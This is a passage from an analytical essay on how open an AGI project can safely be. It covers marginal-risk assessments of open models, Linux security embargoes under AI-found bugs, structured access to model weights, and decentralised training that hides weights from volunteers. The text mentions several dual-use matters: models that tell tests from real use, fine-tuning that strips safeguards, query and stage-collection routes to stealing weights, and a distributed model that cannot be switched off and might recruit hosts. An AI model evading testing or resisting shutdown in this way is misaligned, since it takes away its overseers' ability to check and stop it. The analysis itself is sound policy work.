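Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two threats and got opposite results. They found that open image models posed considerable marginal risk because they let people with no expertise make fake sexual images of specific individuals, sometimes on a phone, and nobody could recall the models. The marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models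 to find flaws first.

The second result depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anthropic's policy of reserving Claude Mythos for approved organisations can be seen as an attempt to keep that true. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete by these standards. Those six hadn't shown an increase in risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

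OpenAI applied the idea to gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports OpenAI's conclusions that attackers could not fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The maliciously tuned version generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

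This was a more demanding test than checking whether the released model refused bad requests, but the comparisons were uneven. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They also tested a version of o3 without its usual refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. The public couldn't simply download the version they tested, so this comparison probably erred in the opposite direction.

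Benchmarks measure harm indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, use marginal risk to decide how much checking a release needs. A model that surpasses the best closed ones should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. They also argue that an open-weight model is more dangerous than an equally capable closed one, because the developer can't monitor how people use it or cut off their access.

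Small increases in risk can also add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that developers could keep adding small marginal risks until one of them released something unacceptably dangerous. Suppose each release is 5 per cent riskier than the last, and everyone agrees that 5 per cent is acceptable. After twenty releases the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times what it was at the start. OpenAI's first question partly solves this, because the High level doesn't change when a competitor releases something. Measuring increases from a fixed date would also help.

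### Recognising danger too late

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't deal with "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has thought of yet. Seger and colleagues point out that people have often discovered a model's abilities only after its release. Testing has since become harder in one respect, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Tse and colleagues note. They recommend testing again whenever a developer materially changes the data, training methods, tools or form of release.

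Once a model is public, its developer may be able to do little in response to a new test. Kapoor and colleagues note that websites can stop hosting the weights, but people can still pass copies directly to each other. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the response to come from the wider world.

A dangerous file can remain available after a maintainer deletes it from a public code repository. Copies made before the deletion still contain the file, and full copies made afterward normally include it in the repository's history. The record of the deletion may also help people find it.

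### Two default rules

A project needs a rule for components that nobody has shown to be either dangerous or safe. It could keep them open until someone shows that they are dangerous, or restrict them until someone shows that they are safe.

Under the first rule, the serious mistake is to publish something dangerous. Publication can't be undone, and the harm itself may be the first evidence of the danger. The usual mistake under the second rule is to withhold something harmless. A project can correct this later by publishing, but until then it loses contributors and misses errors they would have found. It may also never publish, because no test can rule out every misuse and a company that profits from a secret has little reason to finish the tests.

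A rough calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a component is dangerous, *H* the harm from publishing it if it is, and *d* the chance that a review would catch the danger. Let the review take *T* months, and let a harmless component bring a benefit of *B* for each month it is public. Holding it back for review is worth it when

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T*.

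If there is a 1 per cent chance of danger and a three-month review catches half of the dangers, the review is worth the delay only when the possible harm, *H*, is greater than about 594 times the monthly benefit, *B*, which is nearly fifty years of benefit. A script for loading data could hardly do that much damage, but the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic might do far more. The calculation assumes that nobody else publishes the same thing during the review, and waiting is worth less if they probably will.

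This favours different rules for different components. A project could reasonably leave ordinary code and most of its web data open by default, and restrict the weights of its most capable models, expert data on dangerous subjects, and the recipes for using that data. Seger and colleagues similarly argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to release at first but may become safe as society's defences improve. Algorithmic insights are the hardest component to set rules for. Contributors need them to do good work and can't forget them afterwards, and if Kaplan is right, they account for much of the recent progress.

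The closed rule would also change how people contribute. On Linux's mailing lists, everyone can read a change before a maintainer decides what to do with it. Maintainers who wanted to check work for danger before it became public would need a private way to receive it, and contributors would have to decide for themselves which ideas to send privately.

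## Can an open project keep one part closed?

The simplest way to combine openness with secrecy is to keep an AGI project's most dangerous components in a closed core and develop the rest in public. Many software projects already have a similar split, but few have had to keep anything secret for more than a few weeks.

### One change on its way through

Suppose a contributor notices that the project's public data-cleaning program throws away too many useful scientific texts and writes a better filter. She can read the old filter, run the new one on a public sample and train a small model on the result. She posts the change, strangers criticise it, and a maintainer thinks it looks sound. Up to this point, the process is like the one for a change to Linux.

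The maintainer still can't tell whether the filter will improve the real system, which is trained on secret data with a secret method. A small public run is a poor guide because many techniques help only in large runs. An integrator, who has access to both parts, has to copy the filter into the private version, train with it and compare the results. If the run fails, the integrator can fix the filter without the contributor or tell her what went wrong, but any useful explanation will also reveal something about the core.

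| What the integrator sends back | How it helps the contributor | What it reveals about the core |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected | She knows whether to try again | Whether the idea works there |
| A score | She can tell a near miss from a bad idea | How well the idea works, and after many tries, which methods suit the core |
| An error log | She can often find the fault | Names of files and functions, the model's size, sometimes scraps of data |
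| The text that caused the failure | She can reproduce the fault | The secret data itself |

For the first two rows, we can calculate the most information that could escape. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so a thousand of them carry at most 125 characters of ordinary text. A score from 0 to 999 carries up to about ten bits, so a thousand scores could carry about 1,250 characters, or roughly 200 words. Nobody could extract a large model's weights that way, because they fill hundreds of gigabytes, but an algorithmic insight may fit in a sentence. A rival could submit ten versions of a training trick and learn from the scores which one works at full scale, at the project's expense.

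Withholding the score doesn't entirely solve this. If the filter appears in the next public release, everyone can infer that it passed. The project could merge changes at random intervals or include some that made no difference, but that would mislead its contributors.

### Yudkowsky's standards for closure

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a closed part inside an open organisation is inadequate for AGI. In November 2017 he listed what a good AGI project would need, and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, released the list five years later as Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. One of the six requirements is "closure", the ability to keep code and ideas inside a trustworthy group when the normal habit is to publish. He described three levels of it:

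- **Token.** Everyone accepts that some colleagues want to keep code, architecture and some ideas secret. Nobody forces them to publish, but holding back has a moderate personal cost, because somebody always objects that another group will publish something similar in six months.
- **Improving.** Some members understand why certain work must not get out, and they form a closed silo with the leaders' approval. Their colleagues don't treat their caution as boasting or as an excuse for not writing papers.
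- **Adequate.** Everyone on the project understands and agrees with closure, and they silo information whenever some of them don't need to know it.

Yudkowsky then considered what happens when two projects join, and in effect gave the combined project the lower of their two grades. If one has adequate closure and the other is only improving, he wrote, the combined project is improving, which he counts as inadequate, and the closed section is "a silo within an open organization".

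He accepts silos, since an adequate project has them too, but he objects that in the weaker kind of project, many of the people outside the silo don't agree that it should exist. Those people may later run the organisation. Separately, he says the board of an adequate project wouldn't object to its technical leaders being ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly tried to open-source the AI.

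Whether this rules out a closed core depends on who counts as "on the project". Nobody could get two thousand Linux-style contributors a year to understand and agree with keeping the core closed. But a core team could treat them as suppliers, as a secretive company does when it uses open-source software written by strangers. Then only the core team would have to agree. The outside contributors would lose any say over the core, and their work would reach it only if the team chose to use it.

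### The dangerous year

Yudkowsky's standard rests on his forecast that, for at least a year, a project would have an AGI but be unable to align it well enough to stop other people from destroying the world. During that time, anyone with the code could destroy the world by removing the safety measures and running it at full power. He thought the world would end if the code leaked widely, and very probably end if several governments stole it, because each would fear the others and at least one would fail to grasp the danger. He also expected that leaked ideas alone could let someone build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour.

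Under those assumptions, almost no benefit from outside contributors could justify keeping a closed core inside an open project. Let *q* be the extra chance of a leak from this arrangement, *L* the harm from a leak, and *V* the value of the extra contributions. The arrangement is worthwhile if *V* > *q* × *L*. If a leak would end the world, *L* is so large that *q* × *L* exceeds almost any *V*, even when *q* is small.

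The answer changes if a leak would not be fatal. An attacker with stolen code may lack the chips to run it at a dangerous scale, or other AIs may be able to contain the resulting AI. The project would then lose part of its lead, and it could reasonably accept some extra risk in return for thousands of people finding its mistakes.

Yudkowsky's plan also needs a project at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals. Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind a closed one in December 2026, although companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. If rivals would catch up in three months anyway, even a perfectly closed project would have only that long. A silo would be easier to maintain for three months, but it wouldn't allow the year of safety work that Yudkowsky thought necessary.

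His claim about ideas is harder to dismiss. If it is even roughly right, a project that restricts access to its weights but discusses its training methods in public still reveals most of what it is trying to keep secret.

### BigCode and Android

BigCode was an open collaboration that trained language models to write code. The companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow led it and supplied the computing power. It had 675 participants by May 2023, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit. They could then join any working group, and a steering committee decided matters the groups couldn't settle themselves.

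The project published the weights of its main model, StarCoder, and 6.4 terabytes of code for training, but it restricted access to two other datasets. The first was the original 102 terabytes from which it had selected that code. Only the project's stewards could access this data, which they might need to trace licences and origins. The second was a set of 12,000 code samples in which workers had marked names, email addresses, passwords and other private information. Researchers could apply for access, which was decided case by case.

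The team used those samples to train a program that detects private information, then used the program to mask such information in StarCoder's training data. This is about the best case for a project with one closed part, because everyone got a cleaner public dataset and few contributors needed to see the closed one for their work.

Keeping one part closed would usually be harder for an AGI project. BigCode was protecting privacy and respecting licences, and it published the weights, which are the part a dangerous project would most want to guard. The material it kept closed wasn't very secret either. The samples came from public code, and Hughes and colleagues report that 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries marked them, more than twice as many people as had joined the project.

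Google keeps new code for Android, its operating system for phones, private until release. It used to develop some of Android in public, but in March 2025 it moved all of the work into private branches, while promising to keep publishing the source code after each release. Google said it did this for convenience, because the public and private versions kept diverging. Anybody can still read, copy and change the published code, but an outsider who wants to improve Android is working from an old version and can't see whether Google's engineers have already solved the same problem.

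### How an embargo works

Security fixes are the best-documented part of the work that open projects keep closed. An *embargo* is an agreed period in which only a few people know of a security flaw, so that they can prepare a fix before the flaw is made public and attackers learn of it.

A person who finds such a flaw in the Linux kernel by traditional methods writes privately to the maintainers of the affected code and often to a small team of security officers. The recipients can bring in other trusted people to help. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows them to hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, but only to give organisations time to test it and roll it out. The security team can't sign non-disclosure agreements because it isn't a formal body, but it promises to keep the private discussions confidential, even after the embargo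 on the fix ends.

Most people get Linux from a distributor such as Debian, Red Hat or Amazon, which packages the kernel with other software. Once a fix exists, the person who found the flaw can tell the distributors through a private mailing list called linux-distros. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names twenty members and sets out their duties. A member may tell a colleague only if that colleague has to help fix the flaw for the distributor's users or, in rare extreme cases, protect its most essential infrastructure. The colleague must first accept the same terms. Members may not ship the fix to customers early, even without explaining it. Anyone who causes a leak must urgently report it, investigate it and tell the list how far it spread.

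This is a need-to-know rule inside an open-source community, but the embargo can last at most fourteen days. The person who reported the flaw must then publish enough detail for everybody else to fix it.

Some critics of the fourteen-day limit want more time. Johannes Segitz of the distributor SUSE complained that it led people to spread the information privately and tell the list only near the end, in a comment quoted in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (Solar Designer, 2023). Solar Designer, who runs the list, had already conceded that fourteen days might be too short for some flaws, particularly those in processors. He was glad that almost nobody had brought processor flaws to the list.

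### Four hours in May

Kernel developers often post the code for a security fix in public without saying what it is for, and explain its importance only on the private lists. They hope the fix will go unnoticed for a few days among thousands of other changes.

In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim followed this practice with a serious flaw known as Dirty Frag. Somebody else spotted the public change, worked out what it fixed and announced it. Openwall records that the planned five-day embargo ended after about four hours. A second researcher had independently found one of the underlying flaws nine hours after Kim reported it. A week later, another Linux embargo, planned to last until 20 May, ended in less than four hours.

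AI could make both kinds of failure more common. A model can examine each public change as it arrives, and many people can use models to examine the same code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) quotes the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who said that AI-written bug reports had suddenly gone from "slop" to real findings that spring. Openwall's times don't show whether anyone used AI to decode Kim's fix.

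If AI had shortened embargoes in general, the effect should appear in the list's records, which Openwall publishes for each year.

| Period | Reports | Reports per month | Median embargo, days | Average embargo, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| January to July 2025 | 44 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| January to October 2026 | 139 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 |

The number of reports per month more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the median embargo shortened by only about seven hours. The average embargo rose, partly because of odd cases such as the longest of 2026, which lasted 58 days. The sender of that report had asked for 90 days, and it was eventually made public under the heading "AI slop". September's median was only 2.1 days, but there were only nine reports that month, and the median returned to 5.0 days in October.

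These figures leave out the largest change, because they include only flaws that somebody brought to the private list. Bugs that are public from the start have no embargo to count in the median. According to *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026), a thread about the kernel's security instructions, Linus Torvalds proposed a rule on 6 May making every security bug found by AI public. Two days later Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, posted wording to that effect. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that it went into the documentation for Linux 7.1.

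The kernel team favored immediate disclosure because it had found that several researchers using AI tended to report the same bug, often on the same day, so secrecy delayed the fix without keeping attackers away. Immediate disclosure could still draw attention to an obscure flaw, but the person who found it can't tell how many others know about it.

Under the new rule, the fix and a description are public, but the "reproducer", a program that triggers the bug, goes privately to the maintainers. The kernel developers now keep only a working demonstration of a flaw secret, rather than its existence. Withholding the reproducer may not delay a capable attacker for long, since AI tools can often write one too, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

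Other maintainers had reached similar conclusions. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote that he was tempted to assume anyone could find an AI-discovered flaw and to stop embargoing such flaws. He also worried that AI companies train on what users type, so a developer who asked a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw might expose it to other users. A day later he added that his projects' private procedures, which allow embargoes of up to 90 days, were "bursting at the seams". Replying in the same discussion, Coopersmith (2026) listed the kernel and three widely used internet name servers, BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, as projects whose maintainers seemed to agree. Two of the three name server projects still sent embargoed reports to the list that week, though they asked for embargoes of only about two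 days.

### Projects that closed their code

Some organisations responded to the same AI tools by publishing less. Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, closed its main code in April 2026 after five years as open source. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compared publishing code to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault", because AI could now scan it systematically for weaknesses. The company released a separate version, Cal.diy, under an open-source licence. The code it runs for customers had already diverged considerably from that version, with major rewrites of how it handles logins and data.

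Cal.diy is open by any normal definition, but it isn't part of Cal.com's commercial product. A volunteer who improves it has no assurance that the improvement will reach the commercial service, and can't inspect that service's login code, which is the code that most needs checking. An AGI project could drift into the same arrangement, with a public version for hobbyists and a private one for the important work.

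NHS England, which runs the English health service, ordered staff to make all its code repositories private by default from 11 May, except in special cases, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Patient Safety Learning reported that the order followed a warning from researchers with access to Claude Mythos, who had found that the model could expose severe flaws in software the NHS used. One of the researchers who found the flaws said closing the code "will not improve security".

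Three days after the deadline, the British government published different advice. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026), from the Government Digital Service and the science ministry, attributes most of the risk to weaknesses in running systems and slow repairs. Publishing the code doesn't create those weaknesses, but it can modestly help attackers find them, and AI may increase that help. The guidance recommends keeping code open by default and closing it "sparingly and deliberately", in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, written for the Open Source Security Foundation, complained that NHS England had published no account of the threat and no evidence that closing several hundred repositories had deprived attackers of a meaningful advantage.

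NHS England also couldn't take back the code it had already released. The developer Terence Eden wrote in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that he had helped make sure there were backups of every repository, which the licences allowed people to republish. An attacker could run a model over one of those copies. Closing a repository mainly protects code written afterwards, so it would do more for Cal.com's rewritten login system than for an NHS program unchanged since April. Attackers also don't always need source code. Anthropic expected the work of Mythos's first users to include testing finished programs without it.

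Both cases involve ordinary software with accidental flaws. The defender can remove the danger by fixing the flaw, so outside reviewers are valuable and there is a good argument for staying open. Dangerous AI weights don't have that remedy, because finding out that a model can help design a pathogen doesn't make copies of it harmless. The British guidance would be a poor reason to publish such a model.

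### What the split costs

The closed core gets poorer review than the rest of the project. Linux kernel developers know this from their own private fixes, and the kernel documentation gives it as a reason to handle most bugs publicly. A small closed group is more likely to overlook a legitimate use that the fix will break, and it can test on fewer machines. It also loses the automated checks that run on publicly posted patches. These disadvantages apply even to a patch of a few lines that becomes public within a week, and an AGI project would be accepting them permanently for its most complicated and dangerous component.

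Secrecy about the core can also make the open part less useful to the people who depend on it. In an embargo discussion reproduced by Greg KH (2026), Tarreau said he had begun removing unnecessary details from the descriptions of security fixes. Yves-Alexis Perez replied that this hid important fixes from the distributors who had to pass them on, and that distributors already missed things when nobody warned them. In a split AGI project, contributors would regularly come across changes that nobody was allowed to explain.

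Some volunteers would probably leave. A volunteer may accept having a patch rejected if given a reason, but it is harder to keep contributing when the core team says only that the patch failed on something secret. Those who care most about openness would have the strongest reason to leave, and they may be the people most willing to challenge the core team. They can use the open code to start a rival project with no closed core.

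The integrators hold the most sensitive positions in the project. They see the secret parts and all the public proposals, and they decide which failures to explain. A thief or a foreign government would want to recruit one. An integrator could also take an outsider's idea and credit it to the core team, and the outsider would have no way to find out. The project could divide the job so that no single integrator sees everything, but somebody would still have to test the finished system. With too few integrators, changes from thousands of contributors would wait in a queue, but adding integrators would increase the chance of a leak.

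### From weeks to years

Linux's record is encouraging for keeping a secret for a week, but less so for keeping one for years. If the two embargoes that collapsed within hours were the only failures among the 139 in 2026, and each embargo lasted a week, the failure rate was about 1.4 per cent a week. At that rate, a secret would have about a 47 per cent chance of lasting a year, or (1 − 2/139)⁵², and about a 10 per cent chance of lasting three.

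That is only a rough guide, and it could be wrong in either direction. Anyone can search the code for software flaws, while a rival may need costly experiments to rediscover a training method. The core of an AGI project could also have guards, locked machines and legal contracts, none of which linux-distros relies on. But its contents would be worth far more to a thief than a bug that distributors will soon fix. Openwall's records would also miss any undetected leak, such as a member passing a flaw to a spy agency.

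Members of linux-distros have little reason to resent the secrecy, because they know when it will end and that everyone will then get the details. Secrecy around a closed core for AGI might have no end date, so the core's members would have to keep agreeing with the policy through job changes, quarrels and new leadership. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by adequate closure.

A software flaw is also far less useful to attackers once users install the fix, so a leak of the old exploit matters less each month. But stolen weights could become usable by more people as the chips needed to run them get cheaper.

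## Can people contribute to a system they cannot copy?

Anyone with a copy of the weights can leak them, so a project's organizers would prefer that contributors work without one. They could keep the model on the project's own machines and let people work on it remotely. They could also divide the model among many volunteers so that none has all of it, or remove the dangerous knowledge and share the rest.

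### Working from a distance

In an early forum debate about open-source AGI, one participant wrote that a project should ideally let trustworthy people study its code, but only somewhere they couldn't carry it away. They thought even this was risky, because revealing that a project had an AGI would make it a target for spies.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) develops a similar idea for AI models. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface, without giving them a file they could copy.

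He thought that holding back part of the file was a poor substitute. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This stopped only the people who couldn't replace the code, whether their purposes were good or bad. Anyone who found a replacement online could use the model fully.

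A developer that offers a model through an interface can see how people use it. OpenAI, Shevlane's main example, sorted uses of its GPT-3 models into those it generally considered safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case. It could monitor customers, end their access and change the rules later. A developer also has to stop users from altering the model or rebuilding it elsewhere, because they could then ignore the rules.

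Contributors can do more through an interface than ask questions. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model detects when people are testing it. She writes a program that records activity in certain layers while the model answers 500 questions, and tries it at home on a small open-weight model. The project then checks the program, runs it on the secret model and returns the measurements.

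The project would have to limit how much each program could return. If the weights fill 500 gigabytes and each job returns at most 10 megabytes, stealing them this way would take 50,000 jobs. But 10 megabytes is more than enough to describe the network's size and layout. Shevlane left open whether outsiders could safely study individual neurons or only broader patterns. He suggested giving deeper access to approved researchers who agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

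A contributor could also fine-tune the model remotely by sending training examples. The project would train a private copy on them and let her test the result. The project would have to check the examples first, since fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

A rival can collect a model's answers to ordinary questions and train another model on them, although limiting how many questions each user can ask slows this down. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers stole one layer of a commercial language model with a limited number of queries.

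Most of the burden falls on the developer, who has to run the service, review what people upload and pay for the computing. Shevlane thought this might be too much for small laboratories, and proposed a shared platform that would host many groups' models and employ experts to decide on access. Companies now routinely sell the use of their models through an interface, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing extended this to a riskier model for selected organisations. Most of Shevlane's ideas for deeper access were only proposals when he wrote.

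Sometimes a model has to run on the user's own machine. Shevlane's example is a self-driving car, which can't count on an internet connection. Developers can encrypt the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key, and store the key in hardware that is difficult to open. Another method adds extra weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them. Shevlane called this an uphill struggle, because the user has the machine and can keep trying to get around the protections.

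Secure hardware may be more useful on the project's side. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted even from the computer's owner, and can prove to an outsider which program they are running. A contributor could then run a private test on a secret model without seeing the model or revealing the test to the project. But researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections, often by tampering with the hardware.

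### Downloads for vetted people

Seger and colleagues also considered options between a closed model and a public one, such as letting only vetted people download the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) sets out a similar scheme with several tiers. Most models could stay open. If a leading model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox", a closed-off environment, without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier.

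They compare the vetted downloads to dbGaP and UK Biobank, biomedical data collections that are open only to approved users and hold them to security standards. Such controls work tolerably well when the main danger is a careless or dishonest researcher exposing patients' records. But a leaked AI model could also harm people who had nothing to do with the research, and whoever got it could use it immediately.

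Downloading a model is far better for a contributor than using it through an interface, because she can take it apart, run thousands of failed experiments without asking anyone and keep working if the project's developers lose interest. But giving her a download is close to a full release to one person. The developers cannot monitor her or take the model back if she changes jobs, and anyone who breaks into her computer gets everything she had.

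A licence can forbid misuse but can't prevent it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people in China allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A project that vets people before they download a model also does so only once, while the copy may last for decades. A sandbox avoids this problem because the project can keep reconsidering who has access.

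### Dividing a model among volunteers

When people train a model together over the internet, each group usually has a complete copy. Prime Intellect, a company that organises such training, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, or weights, by having groups of machines in different places train their own copies and periodically combine the changes. According to *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a forum discussion of the model, the company had earlier tried the method on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Four groups that communicated only every 125 steps needed 20 per cent more computing to match training in one cluster. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's weights, so it didn't matter that participants already had them.

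Pluralis Research, another company, wants volunteers to train models that they can't copy. Its founder gave a mainly commercial reason in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024). He argued that training a leading model costs too much for anyone to keep giving such models away, so the people who supply the computing power should own shares in the model and earn money from its use. The shares would be worthless if somebody could extract the weights and run the model more cheaply elsewhere.

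Long wants what he calls a "protocol model". Many people who don't trust each other can train it together, and nobody can extract a usable copy with less computing than it would take to train the model from scratch. Developers who feared misuse would also want their model to be this hard to copy.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every piece of text, called *activations*, and passes an altered list to the next. Pluralis cuts the stack into consecutive stages and gives each volunteer's machine one of them. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how this worked for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters and seven stages:

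1. A coordinating program, which holds no weights, sends some text to a machine with the first stage.
2. That machine runs its layers and returns the activations. The program passes them to a machine with the second stage, and so on to the seventh, which measures how wrong the model's predictions were.
3. The program sends a correction signal back through the same machines in reverse order, and each machine works out how to adjust its own weights.
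4. Several machines hold the same stage. Every 20 training steps they average 5 per cent of their weights, so that their versions don't drift too far apart.

The volunteers contribute computing power and get back the current weights for their own stage and, if Long's plan works, a share of the income. They don't need to contribute ideas. Long and colleagues point out that the code, data and design can all be public while the weights stay inaccessible. This only protects against people who can't afford to train the model again, since a rich rival could do so using the public code, data and design.

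Slow home internet connections are the main technical obstacle. For Pluralis-8B, the activations from one sample of text came to about 671 million bits at each boundary between stages, which would take several seconds to send over a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis solved this by designing the layers so that their output varies in only a few directions. A machine can then send about 51 numbers instead of 5,120 for each word or part of a word, and the receiver can rebuild the full output exactly. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), models that used this kind of compression over 80-megabit links learned as well as models trained over links more than 1,000 times faster.

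### How well it works

Training Pluralis-8B took 40 days in May and June 2026. Contributors supplied 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and the model was trained on 500 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Avraham and colleagues calculated that the run was 63 per cent as efficient as a comparable run in a data centre. The model's error was slightly higher than that of a version they trained centrally for comparison.

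Almost anyone could apply to join. The system checked each volunteer's hardware, connection speed and software, and required each machine to authenticate so that Pluralis could bar anyone who misbehaved. It had room for only 60 contributor machines at a time. Of the 612 applicants, counted by internet address, 208 got in. Contributors could come and go freely, and the run continued through 607 departures.

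The run was small by current standards. It used about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and Kaplan's upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026 is over 3,000 times higher. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest internet-based training runs it considered, including an earlier one from Pluralis, used about a thousandth of the computing power of centralised training.

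The method may work better for larger models. Avraham and colleagues show that doubling the width of each layer doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing inside them, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports an early run that split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages and reached about 65 per cent of data-centre speed. That run was a speed test, and a finished model of that size would need far more training. Pluralis has since tried a 13-billion-parameter model, but its *What is Agora?* describes this as a systems test, and the model trained on only about an eighth as much text as Pluralis-8B.

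Volunteers could join only the five middle stages, which held 20 of the 32 layers. Pluralis kept the first and last stages on its own machines. It also ran machines in the middle stages and saved copies of the stages as training went on, so it could have put the whole model together. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which was true of the volunteers but not necessarily of Pluralis.

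This may be an advantage for a project with a closed core, which could use strangers' computers for the middle of the model and guard the two ends. But volunteers who wanted a model that no company could control didn't get one.

### Making stolen pieces incompatible

A patient volunteer could try to collect the stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names. Long and colleagues' defence is to keep changing the weights in ways that cancel out.

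Suppose one machine runs a stage that multiplies its input by 6, and a second machine runs the next stage, which multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The machines pick a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its 6 by 2 to get 12, and the second divides its 5 by 2 to get 2.5, so together they still multiply by 30. Next time they pick 3 and end up with 36 and 5/6. An attacker who copied the first stage at the beginning and the second at the end has 6 and 5/6, which multiply to 5 instead of 30.

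Real stages use matrices, which are tables of numbers. If *V* is the last matrix in one stage and *U* the first in the next, the machines generate a random invertible matrix *T* and replace *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. Since *VTT*⁻¹*U* = *VU*, the model behaves as before. Both machines then delete *T*.

Let *p* be the share of the network's machines that an attacker controls, *R* the number of copies of each stage, *S* the number of stages and *T* now the number of these changes during the attack. Long and colleagues estimate that without the defence, the attacker's chance of collecting a full set is about (*pRT*)^*S*, as long as that figure is small. With the defence, the chance is about (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S*, because the pieces have to come from almost the same moment. If *pR* is 1 per cent and there are seven stages, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 changes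 without the defence, but would have a chance of about two in 100 million with it.

The defence adds little to the time and memory a model needs. When Long and colleagues changed a model's weights every 30 seconds while it answered questions, the response time rose by about 3 per cent and the memory needed by 10 per cent. During training, the changes added 1.6 per cent to the time. Two existing models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, worked as well after 10,000 changes as before.

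They also tried to repair a model made of mismatched pieces by training it further. This took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch. A thief could therefore save up to 40 per cent of the computing, which would be tempting if the model were very expensive to train. If training became cheaper, so would the repair.

More seriously, the defence does nothing against someone who holds one machine in every stage at the same moment, because the pieces of the model on those machines fit together. If the network assigned machines to stages at random, an attacker would need about 18 machines on average to cover seven stages, and about 54 to cover the 16 in Orion-100B. A small company could rent that many. Long and colleagues assume that any attacker is tiny compared with the network and that most participants are honest. The network could confine each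 participant to one stage, but that would work only if it could detect one person posing as 18 participants.

Long and colleagues tested all this in simulations on single machines. Avraham and colleagues present the defence as an extension of their system, and the settings they list for Pluralis-8B don't include it. That run also used a different method for updating the weights than the simulations did, so nobody has yet shown that the defence works in a large public run.

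### A model nobody can switch off

People can misuse a model without copying it. A divided model still has to answer questions to earn money, and somebody must decide which questions it may answer. Long expects the participants to govern it together, so that anyone who wanted to retrain it for a harmful purpose would need many others to agree. This would give contributors some power over how others use the model. Shevlane points out that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no such power.

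Shared control also makes the model hard to stop. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his proposal. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but a divided model keeps running as long as enough machines for every stage stay online. Participants would earn money by keeping it running, and a persuasive model might recruit new ones. Outsiders could try to wreck the training by joining and sending bad updates, but a network that was good at detecting cheating would block them. Long still argues that decentralised training would reduce the overall risk, because the data and methods would be public and no single company would have so much power.

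Long and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the weights also hinders safety testing, since nobody can inspect the whole model for unwanted behaviour. They suggest that participants monitor its behaviour together and keep public records. A project that hid the weights this way because it thought its model might be dangerous would give up the ability to examine the model and shut it down, two of the things it most needed. It could keep both by holding a full copy itself, as Pluralis did, but then everyone would have to trust the project.

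### Taking out the dangerous knowledge

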